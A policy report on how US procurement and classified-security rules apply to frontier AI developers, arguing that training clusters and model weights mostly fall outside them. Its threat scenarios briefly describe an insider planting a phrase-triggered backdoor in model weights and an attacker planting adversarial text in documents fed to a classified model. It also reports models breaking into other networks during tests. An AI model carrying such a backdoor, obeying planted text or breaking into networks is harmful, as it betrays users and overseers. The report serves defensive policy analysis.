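# Security conditions in government contracts with AI developers

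## How governments buy AI, and what there is to protect

A security condition is a term in a government contract that requires the supplier to protect the data it receives or the network it works on, or to control which staff can access either. Governments have put such terms in contracts for aircraft and software for decades. They now also include them in contracts with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer. The government customer usually has no copy, and instead sends text to machines that hold one and gets text back.

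An air force can put a fence around an aircraft it buys, but when it buys answers from a model, it depends on buildings it does not own, where a private company does the same work for many other customers. How far a contract's security conditions apply in those buildings depends on who signed the contract and its legal form.

### Who is party to a deal

The buyer is an agency, such as the US Department of Defense (DoD, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and a contracting officer acts for it. DSCA, the DoD agency that handles arms sales to allies, defines a contracting officer as a person with the authority to enter into, administer or terminate contracts. Large programmes may split those jobs among several officers. A general may want tighter security at an AI company, but only an officer with that authority can add the requirement to the contract.

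The main contractor signs with the agency and answers to it. Subcontractors work for the main contractor and have no contract with the agency. A model developer can be either. DoD has signed with OpenAI directly, but other firms have also included OpenAI's model in their bids. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, plans to use it to turn spoken orders into commands for drone swarms, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Anthropic's model has supported the Maven Smart System, a military targeting and data platform that the contractor Palantir runs (Poulson, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*).

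Cloud hosts own the data centres where models and data are stored. According to Toh and Ayoub, DoD awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in 2022. Google is therefore both a host and a developer. A question from an analyst at a military command may pass through an Army workspace, a software firm's interface, a host's servers and a developer's model. A condition that applies to only one of those companies does not bind the others unless the contract requires the main contractor to pass it on to its subcontractors.

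### Three forms of purchase

The standard procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US federal purchases. DoD contracts also follow a supplement to it. Much of the text is ready-made, since the contracting officer inserts the clauses that the regulation prescribes for that kind of purchase, including security clauses.

An agency that needs to buy quickly can instead order from a government-wide schedule. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office, agrees prices and terms with a supplier once, and any eligible agency can then place an order. In August 2025, GSA used this route to offer ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Its next agreement with OpenAI, due to start on 1 October 2026 and run for 27 months, replaces the $1 price with charges based on use, at half the usual rate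 and with no minimum order. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. GSA attaches its own AI terms and conditions to that agreement, and since 2025 the schedule's ordering procedures have been in GSA's own rules, outside the FAR. GSA can therefore set terms for a very large number of users. By its own count, its AI deals have widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees.

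DoD chose the last form, the other transaction agreement, for the frontier developers. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit for Congress, describes it as a deal outside the FAR in which the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper". Agreements officers, who hold a special warrant to sign such deals, write whatever terms they judge necessary. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research by DoD's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the department. They are attractive because companies new to defence work often balk at the government's accounting and intellectual property rules. DoD committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for a class of software purchases.

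The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* covers even a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to, because its definition of a prototype project includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A project that DoD expects to cost more than $100 million needs a written determination from the head of the contracting office. Agreements above $5 million must normally give Congress's auditors access to the records. The section contains no cybersecurity standard, so any security requirements in a prototype agreement, beyond those imposed by other law, must be negotiated.

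If DoD chose a company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the statute also lets DoD award the production work to that company without a new competition, through either another such agreement or a standard contract. Of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, DoD planned to move ten to standard contracts at that point, partly to reduce the risk of overpaying. DoD can also add the ready-made security clauses when it makes this switch.

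### The awards of summer 2025

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI to develop frontier AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and office work. On 14 July, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The OpenAI award is probably the June agreement announced again.

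A ceiling is the most that DoD may spend on a contract. When it signed OpenAI's contract, it legally committed to spend $1,999,998, or one percent of the ceiling. A gap of that size is ordinary in defence contracting. On the same June list, a contract for trainer aircraft electronics has a ceiling of $2.18 billion and an initial commitment of under $9 million. CDAO's July announcement gives only the ceilings for the other three companies.

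Because DoD expected the project to finish by July 2026, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, whose headline sums are spread over many years and may never be paid. The later record does not support this contrast. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal entry as of 31 March 2026, still shows about $2 million committed and an end date moved to June 2027. The public record may be incomplete, and OpenAI could have received money through other agreements. Poulson found one, a $3.5 million deal with US Cyber Command that had paid OpenAI about 75 percent more than the "$200 million" award had committed.

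The size of a contract affects how much a buyer can ask for. Breaking Defense put the full $200 million at 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The $2 million actually committed was about 0.02 percent. A company might accept expensive demands to win later contracts or for its standing in Washington, but it would be unlikely to accept them for $2 million alone.

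### The government's data

Security specialists distinguish three kinds of harm: theft, in which someone reads or copies something without permission (a loss of confidentiality); tampering, in which someone alters it without permission (a loss of integrity); and loss of service, in which it doesn't work when its owner needs it (a loss of availability). These harms mean different things for the government's data, the AI service the government relies on and the developer's own technology.

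Data is the most familiar of these, and it includes more than the documents staff paste into a chat window. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, describes an information-sharing provision in all four of the 2025 agreements. The provision meant DoD could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A foreign intelligence service that stole this material from a developer would learn what the US military worries about and where it plans to use AI.

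Tampering can be hard to notice. Altering a test dataset could let a poor model pass, and altering the records a model searches could make it give a wrong answer even when it works perfectly. An event in the 2026 war with Iran suggests how much harm a bad record can do even without an attacker. Poulson relays CNN's conclusion that an outdated US intelligence entry, which classed an elementary school as a military target, was at least partly to blame for the strike that killed children there. If an AI workspace becomes unavailable, staff who rely on it can't reach the files they keep there.

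### The service the government depends on

An agency can keep every document safe and still be in trouble if its AI model stops answering or gives wrong answers. The US government faced losing access to a model in early 2026, though no attacker was involved. Anthropic refused to let DoD use its model, Claude, for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology within six months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Inks Deal With Pentagon Amid Anthropic Clash* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the outcome as the "apparent cancellation" of Anthropic's federal contracts. US Central Command still used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. A federal judge overturned the ban in August. The government could not immediately stop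 using a supplier it wanted to drop, and an attack that took the service down would not give agencies six months to prepare.

Tampering with the service would change its answers while everything appeared to run normally. Toh and Ayoub, who write about ordinary error rather than sabotage, warn that AI mistakes can cascade until a system marks civilians as targets and misses real threats, and that the officers who should check its output may defer to it. A saboteur would exploit the same weakness but choose which mistakes to cause. Theft here means stolen access. An intruder who can read an analyst's questions can tell from those alone what the analyst is looking for.

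### The developer's weights, code and training systems

A government that buys AI gets the use of a model. The developer still owns the model's weights and the software and machines used to train it, so it is not obvious why a purchasing officer should care how well the company protects them.

One reason to protect a model is that a thief would gain the capability the government is paying for. DoD bought its prototypes to "improve military advantage", in the words of the agreements, and that advantage shrinks if the other side has the same tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, as The Intercept recounts. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of such a model would have the same skill without paying for the training. It would also escape the controls the developer runs on its own servers, such as monitoring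 and the power to close an account. The thief would still need chips and engineers, and the copy would become outdated as developers released better models. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, and a few months' use could be enough for the thief.

The other reason is that a tampered model reaches the buyer. Suppose an insider at a developer alters the training data or code so that the model behaves well except when it meets a certain phrase. The developer ships the altered weights to all its customers, including one on a sealed military network. Sealing the network keeps outsiders away from the model but does not remove a fault already in the weights. An attack on the developer's training systems would disrupt service more slowly at this level, because a model already installed at a host can keep running, but repairs and new versions would stop.

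Developers already have commercial reasons to protect their model weights, since they could lose sales and reputation if the weights were stolen. But the state could lose a military edge, so a developer that spends in proportion to its own loss will spend too little from the state's point of view. The cost of security conditions on weights is a harder objection to answer. A developer can keep government data in a separate environment and apply strict rules only there, but securing only the government's copy of a model that is also sold to the public would not work, because a thief will target the least protected copy. A serious condition on weights therefore changes how the whole company works for one customer that may have committed very little money.

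DoD signed with all four developers before these matters were settled, at least in public. When DefenseScoop asked how the department had checked before the awards that the models were safe for operational use, CDAO did not fully answer. The first agreements were for prototypes, but by the following spring DoD had reached follow-up deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI to put the tools on classified networks, and far more depended on the companies' security. Can a government add the missing protection after signing, before a capable attacker steals what it was meant to protect?

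## Security rules for systems that hold government data

An agency that wants a supplier to provide security can start with the clauses already in federal contracts. For unclassified work, each clause names a kind of government information and sets requirements for any computer system that holds it. More sensitive information carries more requirements. These clauses therefore protect an AI developer's model weights only when the weights are on the same system as the government's data.

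The clause numbers are changing. In 2025 the FAR Council rewrote the FAR, and the basic security clause, FAR 52.204-21, became FAR 52.240-93. Solicitations began using the new number on 1 February 2026, with the same 15 requirements, according to MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. DoD moved its cyber rules into a new Part 240 of the DFARS, but its two main clauses, 252.204-7012 and 252.204-7021, kept their numbers. Both rewrites rest for now on class deviations, which are orders for contracting officers to depart from the printed regulation, so contracts will show a mix of old and new numbers for some time. The Department of War's web page on contractor cybersecurity still used the old number for the basic FAR clause after July 2026.

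### The basic clause

FAR 52.240-93 applies when a contractor's system may hold federal contract information. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* defines this as information "not intended for public release" that the government provides, or that is generated for it, under a contract for a product or service. The definition excludes public web pages and simple payment details but includes almost everything else, even an emailed delivery schedule. The clause covers every system the contractor owns or operates that processes, stores or transmits such information.

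The requirements are basic. The contractor must admit only authorised users and check who they are, escort visitors, wipe storage media before disposal, keep public-facing parts of the network separate from internal ones, fix flaws and scan for malware. It doesn't have to encrypt anything, ask for a second login factor or report an intrusion. It must also impose the clause on subcontractors whose systems may hold the same information. *FAR Clause 52.204-21 Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems*, by ND-ISAC, a defence industry group that shares information about threats, dates the clause to June 2016.

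The clause exempts only commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items, not all commercial products and services. COTS items are those a company sells in quantity to the public and offers to the government unchanged. A chatbot subscription may not qualify, because the FAR defines a COTS item as an item of supply and agencies usually buy a hosted model as a service. A government edition with its own hosting and settings would be even less likely to qualify.

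### DoD's clause for sensitive information

DFARS 252.204-7012 protects "covered defense information", which must meet two conditions. First, it must belong to a category of controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. One such category is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application and carries limits on who may receive it. Second, it must be linked to the contract, either because DoD identified it and gave it to the contractor or because the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in support of the work. These definitions appear in the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, as revised on 29 June 2026. The deviation also applies the clause to commercial purchases, unless the contract is solely for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS)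 items.

Under the clause, systems that a contractor runs for its own purposes, such as the office network where its engineers keep DoD documents, must meet NIST SP 800-171. Cloud services that it runs on the government's behalf must follow DoD's cloud rules instead.

Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which DoD still uses, goes well beyond the basic clause. It has 110 requirements in 14 families, including access control, staff training and physical protection. Users need a second login factor to reach the network. The company must keep logs that trace each action to a person, encrypt CUI when it leaves the protected environment, block network connections by default, control removable drives and train staff to notice signs of an insider threat. It must also write a system security plan that describes the protected system's boundaries and how the company meets each requirement.

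A company that discovers a cyber incident on a covered system must report it to DoD within 72 hours. It must also give DoD any malicious software it has isolated and, on request, access to the affected equipment. Companies might hide intrusions if a report counted against them, so the Department of War text bars contracting officers from treating a report, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security.

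The clause also applies when a contractor uses an outside cloud host. A host that holds covered defense information must provide security equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It must also meet DoD's requirements for incident reporting, malware, preserving evidence, forensic access and damage assessment. In November 2026, the US Justice Department settled a case over the use of a cloud host that involved no known breach. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that two aerospace affiliates, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, had stored engineering and manufacturing documents with the host for 20 months without ensuring that it met this standard.

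### What the CMMC levels add

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which enters contracts through DFARS 252.204-7021, mainly checks whether contractors meet requirements that other clauses already impose. It covers unclassified contractor systems that are used for the work and hold federal contract information or CUI. Purchases solely of COTS items are again exempt.

Level 1 consists of the 15 basic requirements, and the company must assess itself every year. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and the company must assess itself every three years and state each year that it still complies. A company at Level 2 may leave certain gaps open for up to 180 days if it has a plan to close them, but a company at Level 1 may not.

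Only Level 3 adds new security controls. It takes 24 requirements from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to protect CUI that well-resourced attackers are likely to pursue over a long period. The requirements include a round-the-clock security operations centre, active searches for intruders already inside the network, and penetration tests.

DoD contracting officers currently may not require CMMC Level 3, the only level designed with state-backed attackers in mind, even to protect the government's own data. In July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase of CMMC. The accompanying memo instructed officials to remove Level 3 and outside assessments at Level 2 from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a 3 September deviation made the instruction on outside assessments binding.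 By late October a DoD task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but the pause was still in place at a congressional hearing on 18 November.

### The missing rule for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have lacked a standard clause like DoD's. GSA has written its own guide to protecting CUI on contractors' systems. The FAR Council proposed a government-wide rule in January 2025 and published a revised version on 23 June 2026. The revision, described in Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), sets no effective date.

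Under the proposal, the agency would list the CUI involved in each purchase on a form, and a new clause, FAR 52.240-7, would require the contractor to protect it. The contractor's systems would have to meet Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, a newer version than DoD uses. Cloud services would again need security equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, and agencies could add controls from NIST SP 800-172 for critical programmes. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, up from eight in the 2025 draft. The clause would cover commercial services but not COTS items.

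An AI developer that sells a commercial service to a civilian agency would therefore face roughly the same security rules as a defence contractor does now. The form would settle many arguments about which documents need protection. But an agency could not protect a developer's weights just by listing them on the form, because information counts as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy already provides for protecting it.

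### FedRAMP and Impact Level 5

FedRAMP applies to cloud services that hold an agency's information. An assessor checks the service against a Low, Moderate or High baseline, depending on how much harm a breach could do, and an agency then authorises its use. The baselines come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for the government's own systems. FedRAMP also covers widely used commercial services, because its purpose is to let agencies use commercial clouds.

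DoD builds on FedRAMP with its Impact Levels. IL2 is for information that DoD could release or that needs little protection, and IL4 is for CUI. IL5 is for more sensitive CUI and for unclassified national security systems, which are used for intelligence, military command and similar work. An IL5 service must run on equipment physically separate from the equipment that serves non-government customers. Its staff must meet US-person and background-check requirements, and traffic to DoD's network passes through gateways that DoD controls. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's networks, reviews the service and grants a provisional authorisation.

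A model developer can place its model in a host's existing IL5 environment instead of building all of this itself. The host supplies the buildings, separated hardware and vetted staff. The authorisation covers that environment and everything in it, including the copy of the weights installed there, but not copies held elsewhere.

### One developer, three systems

Suppose a developer trains its model on a cluster that holds the weights, the training data and the company's own tests, but nothing from the government. Its public service runs on commercial servers for paying customers. A separate IL5 service runs a copy of the finished model for DoD staff, who type CUI into it. The company has a standard DoD contract with the clauses above. Two further rules, on supply chain risk and on Chinese telecommunications equipment, also apply.

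| Rule | Training cluster | Public service | IL5 service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.240-93, basic safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| DFARS 252.204-7012, NIST SP 800-171 controls | No | No | No, DoD's cloud rules apply instead |
| DFARS 252.204-7012, 72-hour report | No | No | Yes |
| CMMC | No | No | Generally no, if the service runs on DoD's behalf |
| FedRAMP | No | Only if an agency puts its information there | Yes |
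| Impact Level 5 | No | No | Yes |
| DFARS 252.239-7018, supply chain risk | In principle, if the model serves a national security system | No | If it is, or supports, a national security system |
| Ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the public argument about contractor security is about the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. These requirements apply to a fourth system, the office network where the developer's staff keep DoD's briefings and technical documents, but not to the other three. CMMC also applies to the office network.

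The answers also depend on the form of the contract. The 2025 awards to frontier developers were other transaction agreements, so the DFARS clauses bind those companies only if the agreements include them. Some agreements of this type evidently contain CMMC terms, because the July memo that Pillsbury describes instructs agreements officers as well as contracting officers to remove them.

### Does the training cluster really fall outside?

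The "no" entries for the cluster depend on definitions written without AI in mind, so it is worth checking whether those definitions could cover model weights.

The *FAR Overhaul* definition of information covers knowledge in any medium, including numerical form. DoD's definition of technical information includes data sets, executable code and source code. A model's weights, a file of several hundred billion numbers, could plausibly count under either definition.

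The origin of the weights is a bigger problem. Federal contract information must come from the government or be generated for it under a contract. The weights of a model that a developer trained with its own money, for sale to everyone, meet neither condition. The DoD definition is broader because it includes information that a contractor uses in support of the contract, and a company that sells answers from a model uses the weights to produce them. Yet the weights would still have to be controlled technical information or belong to another CUI category. A general-purpose model has military applications, but DoD has not restricted who may receive the commercial version. The argument that weights are CUI would be stronger if the United States put export controls on them, because Mayer Brown lists export-controlled technical data among the common examples of CUI. Without such a restriction,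 the better reading is that ordinary commercial weights fall outside both clauses.

If an engineer copies a marked DoD data set onto the company's cluster to train or test a model, the cluster holds covered defense information and all of DFARS 252.204-7012 applies to it. The 2025 agreements made this a practical possibility because they provided for DoD to share test data with the developers. If DoD pays for a version of the model trained for a military task, the developer has generated those weights for the government under a contract, which closely fits the definition of federal contract information. The weights could also be controlled technical information if DoD limits their distribution.

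NIST SP 800-171 also covers components that protect a system holding CUI, even if they hold none themselves. If one login service controls access to both an office network that holds CUI and the training cluster, that service must meet the standard, but the machines that hold the weights need not.

Two rules apply even to a cluster that contains no government data. Congress has barred agencies from dealing with contractors that use Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work. The developer must therefore keep such equipment out of its training network, with narrow exceptions. The ban does little to protect weights, but it shows that Congress can write a purchasing rule that governs a supplier's whole business.

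The supply chain clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, is more relevant to AI. It applies when DoD buys information technology that is part of a national security system or supports one, and it requires the contractor to mitigate the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert what it supplies. DoD's definition of that risk covers a system's design, manufacturing and maintenance. An insider who planted a hidden behaviour during training would be subverting the design, so in principle the duty should extend to the cluster where the developer trains the model. But the clause lists no controls, and DoD's related powers are mostly to exclude suppliers. The clause also offers little protection against theft of the weights, because it concerns sabotage of what DoD receives, and a thief can copy the weights without changing them.

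### Controls built for drawings

DoD's definition of technical information includes engineering drawings, specifications, process sheets, manuals and technical reports. These examples give a good idea of what the rules are for. Much of the defence industry makes physical things, and DoD developed the rules after spies had taken weapon designs from its suppliers' networks. A stolen drawing does its damage when an adversary reads it. Few people need the drawing at any one time, so it makes sense to mark it, restrict who can read it, encrypt copies that leave the building and wipe the drives that held it.

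Even drawings can be awkward to handle this way. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that a firm hired for heat treatment needs only some of the information in a drawing, but that removing the rest can also remove critical details. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports her testimony and that of Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company received a quote of nearly $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside Level 2 assessment.

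Costs like that give companies a reason to put government data on as few machines as possible, and the rules encourage this. For example, the proposed FAR clause would not cover a laptop that only displays a remote desktop and stores no CUI. This is sensible for drawings, because fewer copies mean fewer places to steal them from. An AI developer can do the same by building a small, well-guarded environment for DoD's files and leaving its training cluster outside. It would then comply fully, but how well to protect its most valuable asset would be left to the company.

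Weights also differ from documents because their value comes from running them rather than reading them. The developer can't lock them in an archive because it keeps them loaded on many machines at once, where researchers alter them and customers send them questions. Many of the requirements in NIST SP 800-171 would still make a training cluster safer, especially the second login factor, the logs and the blocked connections. But the standard contains nothing specific to weights, such as a limit on how much data may leave the machines that run a model. Even for documents, DoD did not consider these requirements sufficient against the most capable attackers, so it created CMMC Level 3.

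DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has acknowledged a similar mismatch in factories. She said in September 2026 that CMMC did not address "how to build cyber resilience for a manufacturing line", MeriTalk reported. A training cluster is more like a production line than a store of files, because an attacker can do harm by changing its output.

NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI, so it does little to prevent tampering with a model. Most training data comes from public or licensed sources, and a spy may gain little by stealing it. Altering it could change how the finished model behaves, but the clauses do not require a developer to track where the data came from or who edited it. For model evaluations, the clauses protect DoD's own test questions if they are CUI, but not the company's tests for dangerous or unreliable behaviour.

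Each new model version that the developer installs in the protected IL5 service could contain a behaviour that someone trained into the weights before the file left the developer. The host can verify that the file arrived intact and scan it for known malicious code, but neither check would find such a behaviour.

The 72-hour reporting requirement in DFARS 252.204-7012 has the same boundary. The developer must tell DoD if intruders break into the IL5 service, but the clause does not require a report if they copy the same weights from the training cluster without touching anything that holds government data.

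## Security rules for classified work

Classified work comes under an older set of rules, which start with the company instead of its computer systems. These rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published online in eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. Part 117 applies to any contract, licence, grant or agreement that requires access to classified information. A developer whose other transaction agreement requires such access must therefore follow Part 117, even if the agreement contains no DFARS clauses.

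### Clearing the company

A developer needs a sponsor to get a clearance and cannot apply on its own. Under the rule's section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), the sponsor must be a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance. Palantir, for example, could sponsor a developer whose model it wanted to run in Maven. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if the developer needs classified information to bid.

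The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these requests for DoD and, if it agrees, grants a facility clearance, which despite its name belongs to the company. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must all hold personal clearances. The senior manager's duties in the eCFR include staying "fully informed of the facility's classified operations", so that person can't leave classified work to the other two.

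A company needs a further approval for its safeguards before it can store classified material. A developer could operate without this approval if its engineers do classified work only at a cloud host's site or on a military base.

DCSA publishes no processing time. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, reports that the agency handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. The agency may grant an interim clearance while it finishes its investigation.

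### Foreign owners and investors

DCSA also reviews whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. It checks whether a foreign interest has power over the company's management that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. The factors it weighs include the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States and the sensitivity of the information. If DCSA finds such power, the company gets no access to classified information until it has put an acceptable remedy in place.

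| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that it keeps the investor away from classified information |
| A right to board representation, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most sensitive categories may need a separate government decision |
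| Ownership or control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |

A developer that had sold a small stake to an overseas sovereign wealth fund would probably need one of the first two. DCSA can also require a plan that separates the company's email and networks from those of its foreign owner. This affects a company's ordinary business more than most security clauses do, but the purpose is still to protect classified information and the work that uses it.

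DoD wants to extend the review to unclassified work. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), published on 7 May, would require companies with contracts above $5 million to disclose their foreign ties and, where DoD found a risk, to reduce it within 90 days. Purchases of commercial products and services, such as chatbot subscriptions, would be exempt unless a senior DoD official decided that a contract put sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. The proposal would amend the DFARS, so it would not automatically cover prototype agreements either.

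### Cleared staff and the DD 254

To see classified information, an employee must have a favourable decision from the government, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. Cleared employees also take insider threat training every year. The company must keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up what Part 117 calls a "cache" of cleared employees. To fill a job quickly, it can request a clearance for a recruit who has accepted a written offer. DCSA can also grant temporary access, normally for no more than a year.

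The agency then specifies what is classified in each contract, usually on a form called the DD 254. The contractor must follow this guidance and request it if a classified contract arrives without it. DCSA may let the contractor advise on the form, but the agency makes the final decision.

For an AI contract, the form could cover the questions analysts type, the documents the model searches and the answers it gives. It would not normally cover the weights of a commercial model, which the developer made with its own money and from its own data. But the weights of a version trained on classified documents would probably have to be classified, because language models can reproduce passages from their training data, and Part 117 requires contractors to carry over classification markings when they restate classified information in a new form.

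### The network and the May 2026 agreements

DoD must also authorise the network on which the model will run. IL6 covers information up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* cites an April 2026 notice in which the Defense Information Systems Agency defined IL7 as Top Secret. IL6 and IL7 networks are closed, and their administrators need clearances.

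On 1 May 2026, DoD announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on IL6 and IL7 networks, and added Oracle hours later. In its statement, DoD described the purpose as "lawful operational use". It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over permitted uses.

The eight companies have different roles. According to TechSpot, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments where models run. Nvidia offers open models, whose weights anyone can download. Reflection was also developing open models but had not yet released one. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, provides xAI's Grok model.

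The announcement had less immediate effect than the list of companies suggests. A DoD spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling details. Amazon and Microsoft had long done classified work, and it was unclear how much the agreements changed their existing arrangements, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. DoD did not disclose payments, start dates or security terms.

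By September, though, some of the models were in use. Emil Michael, DoD's head of research and engineering, said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He also estimated that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Newer AI suppliers said DoD had cut the time to bring them on to secret and top-secret networks to less than three months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). It had previously taken 18 months or longer. Reuters does not break the new figure down by step, so it's hard to tell which steps became faster. DoD may have relaxed some checks, but a developer that moves into a host's authorised environment also avoids most of the building work,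 and interim clearances can shorten the wait for staff. Fortune (2026) also describes a market of firms that help the government use commercial models securely, which one founder estimated was worth perhaps $2 billion.

### Two copies of the same model

The original weights stay on the developer's training cluster, and a copy has to cross to the classified network.

DoD's announcement doesn't describe the procedure for these models, but transfers to closed networks generally follow the same steps. The developer exports the weights as a file and signs it digitally, so that the recipient can detect any later change. Staff scan the file, then carry it across on approved storage media or send it through a gateway that lets data in but not out. Cleared staff on the other side check the signature, test the model and install it. Every update has to go through the same process. Michael's remark about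 newer versions of ChatGPT indicates that updates do get through. He also said that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", so DoD will presumably want updates often.

Once installed, this copy is hard to steal because analysts can send it questions but cannot copy the file. A few cleared administrators can access the weights, and the developer may have no access. Anthropic argues that it cannot control its models once they are deployed in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It made this argument in a 96-page court filing, described in WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Anthropic has reason to state the point strongly in a lawsuit, but the claim fits the way closed networks operate.

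Part 117 gives none of this protection to the original model on the developer's cluster. That cluster holds no classified information, so its administrators need no clearances and DCSA has no reason to inspect it. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model from the developer instead of the classified network would not get the results of any extra training for military use, or the government's questions and documents, but it would get nearly all of the model's general ability.

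If an attacker stole the original model's weights, the classified copy would also become less safe. The attacker could run the model on its own machines and search for as long as it liked for text that causes wrong answers. Such text often works on other copies too, so the attacker could plant it in documents that it expects US analysts to collect and feed to the classified copy.

Open models are an exception because anyone can download them, so there is no need to steal them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security, and TechSpot notes that users can inspect and modify such models. But attackers can inspect them too, so DoD still has to guard against tampering and planted text.

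DoD might try to use the facility clearance to protect the original as well. To hold a clearance, a company must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests" in DCSA's judgment. A developer that was careless with one of the world's most capable models might fail that test. However, Part 117 contains no controls for commercial weights, so the developer would have no standard to meet. DCSA's main threat would be to take away the clearance, but DoD would then lose a supplier it had just hurried onto its networks.

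### Who may work on the original

A developer can staff a classified deployment with a small team of US citizens. Extending the same vetting to everyone who works on the original weights would be much harder, because non-citizens do not qualify for a security clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the only substitute, a limited access authorisation. This authorisation goes no higher than Secret, covers a single programme and ends with it. Part 117 allows it only in rare cases where someone has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available, so a company could not use it to staff a research department.

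A developer could not volunteer to put all its researchers through the clearance process, even if all of them were citizens. The ban on a "cache" of cleared employees limits clearance requests to people who need classified information for a contract, and training a commercial model requires no classified information. To require clearances for these researchers, the government would have to change the rule or find a legal basis for classifying the model's weights. A developer would then have to move its foreign researchers off its main models.

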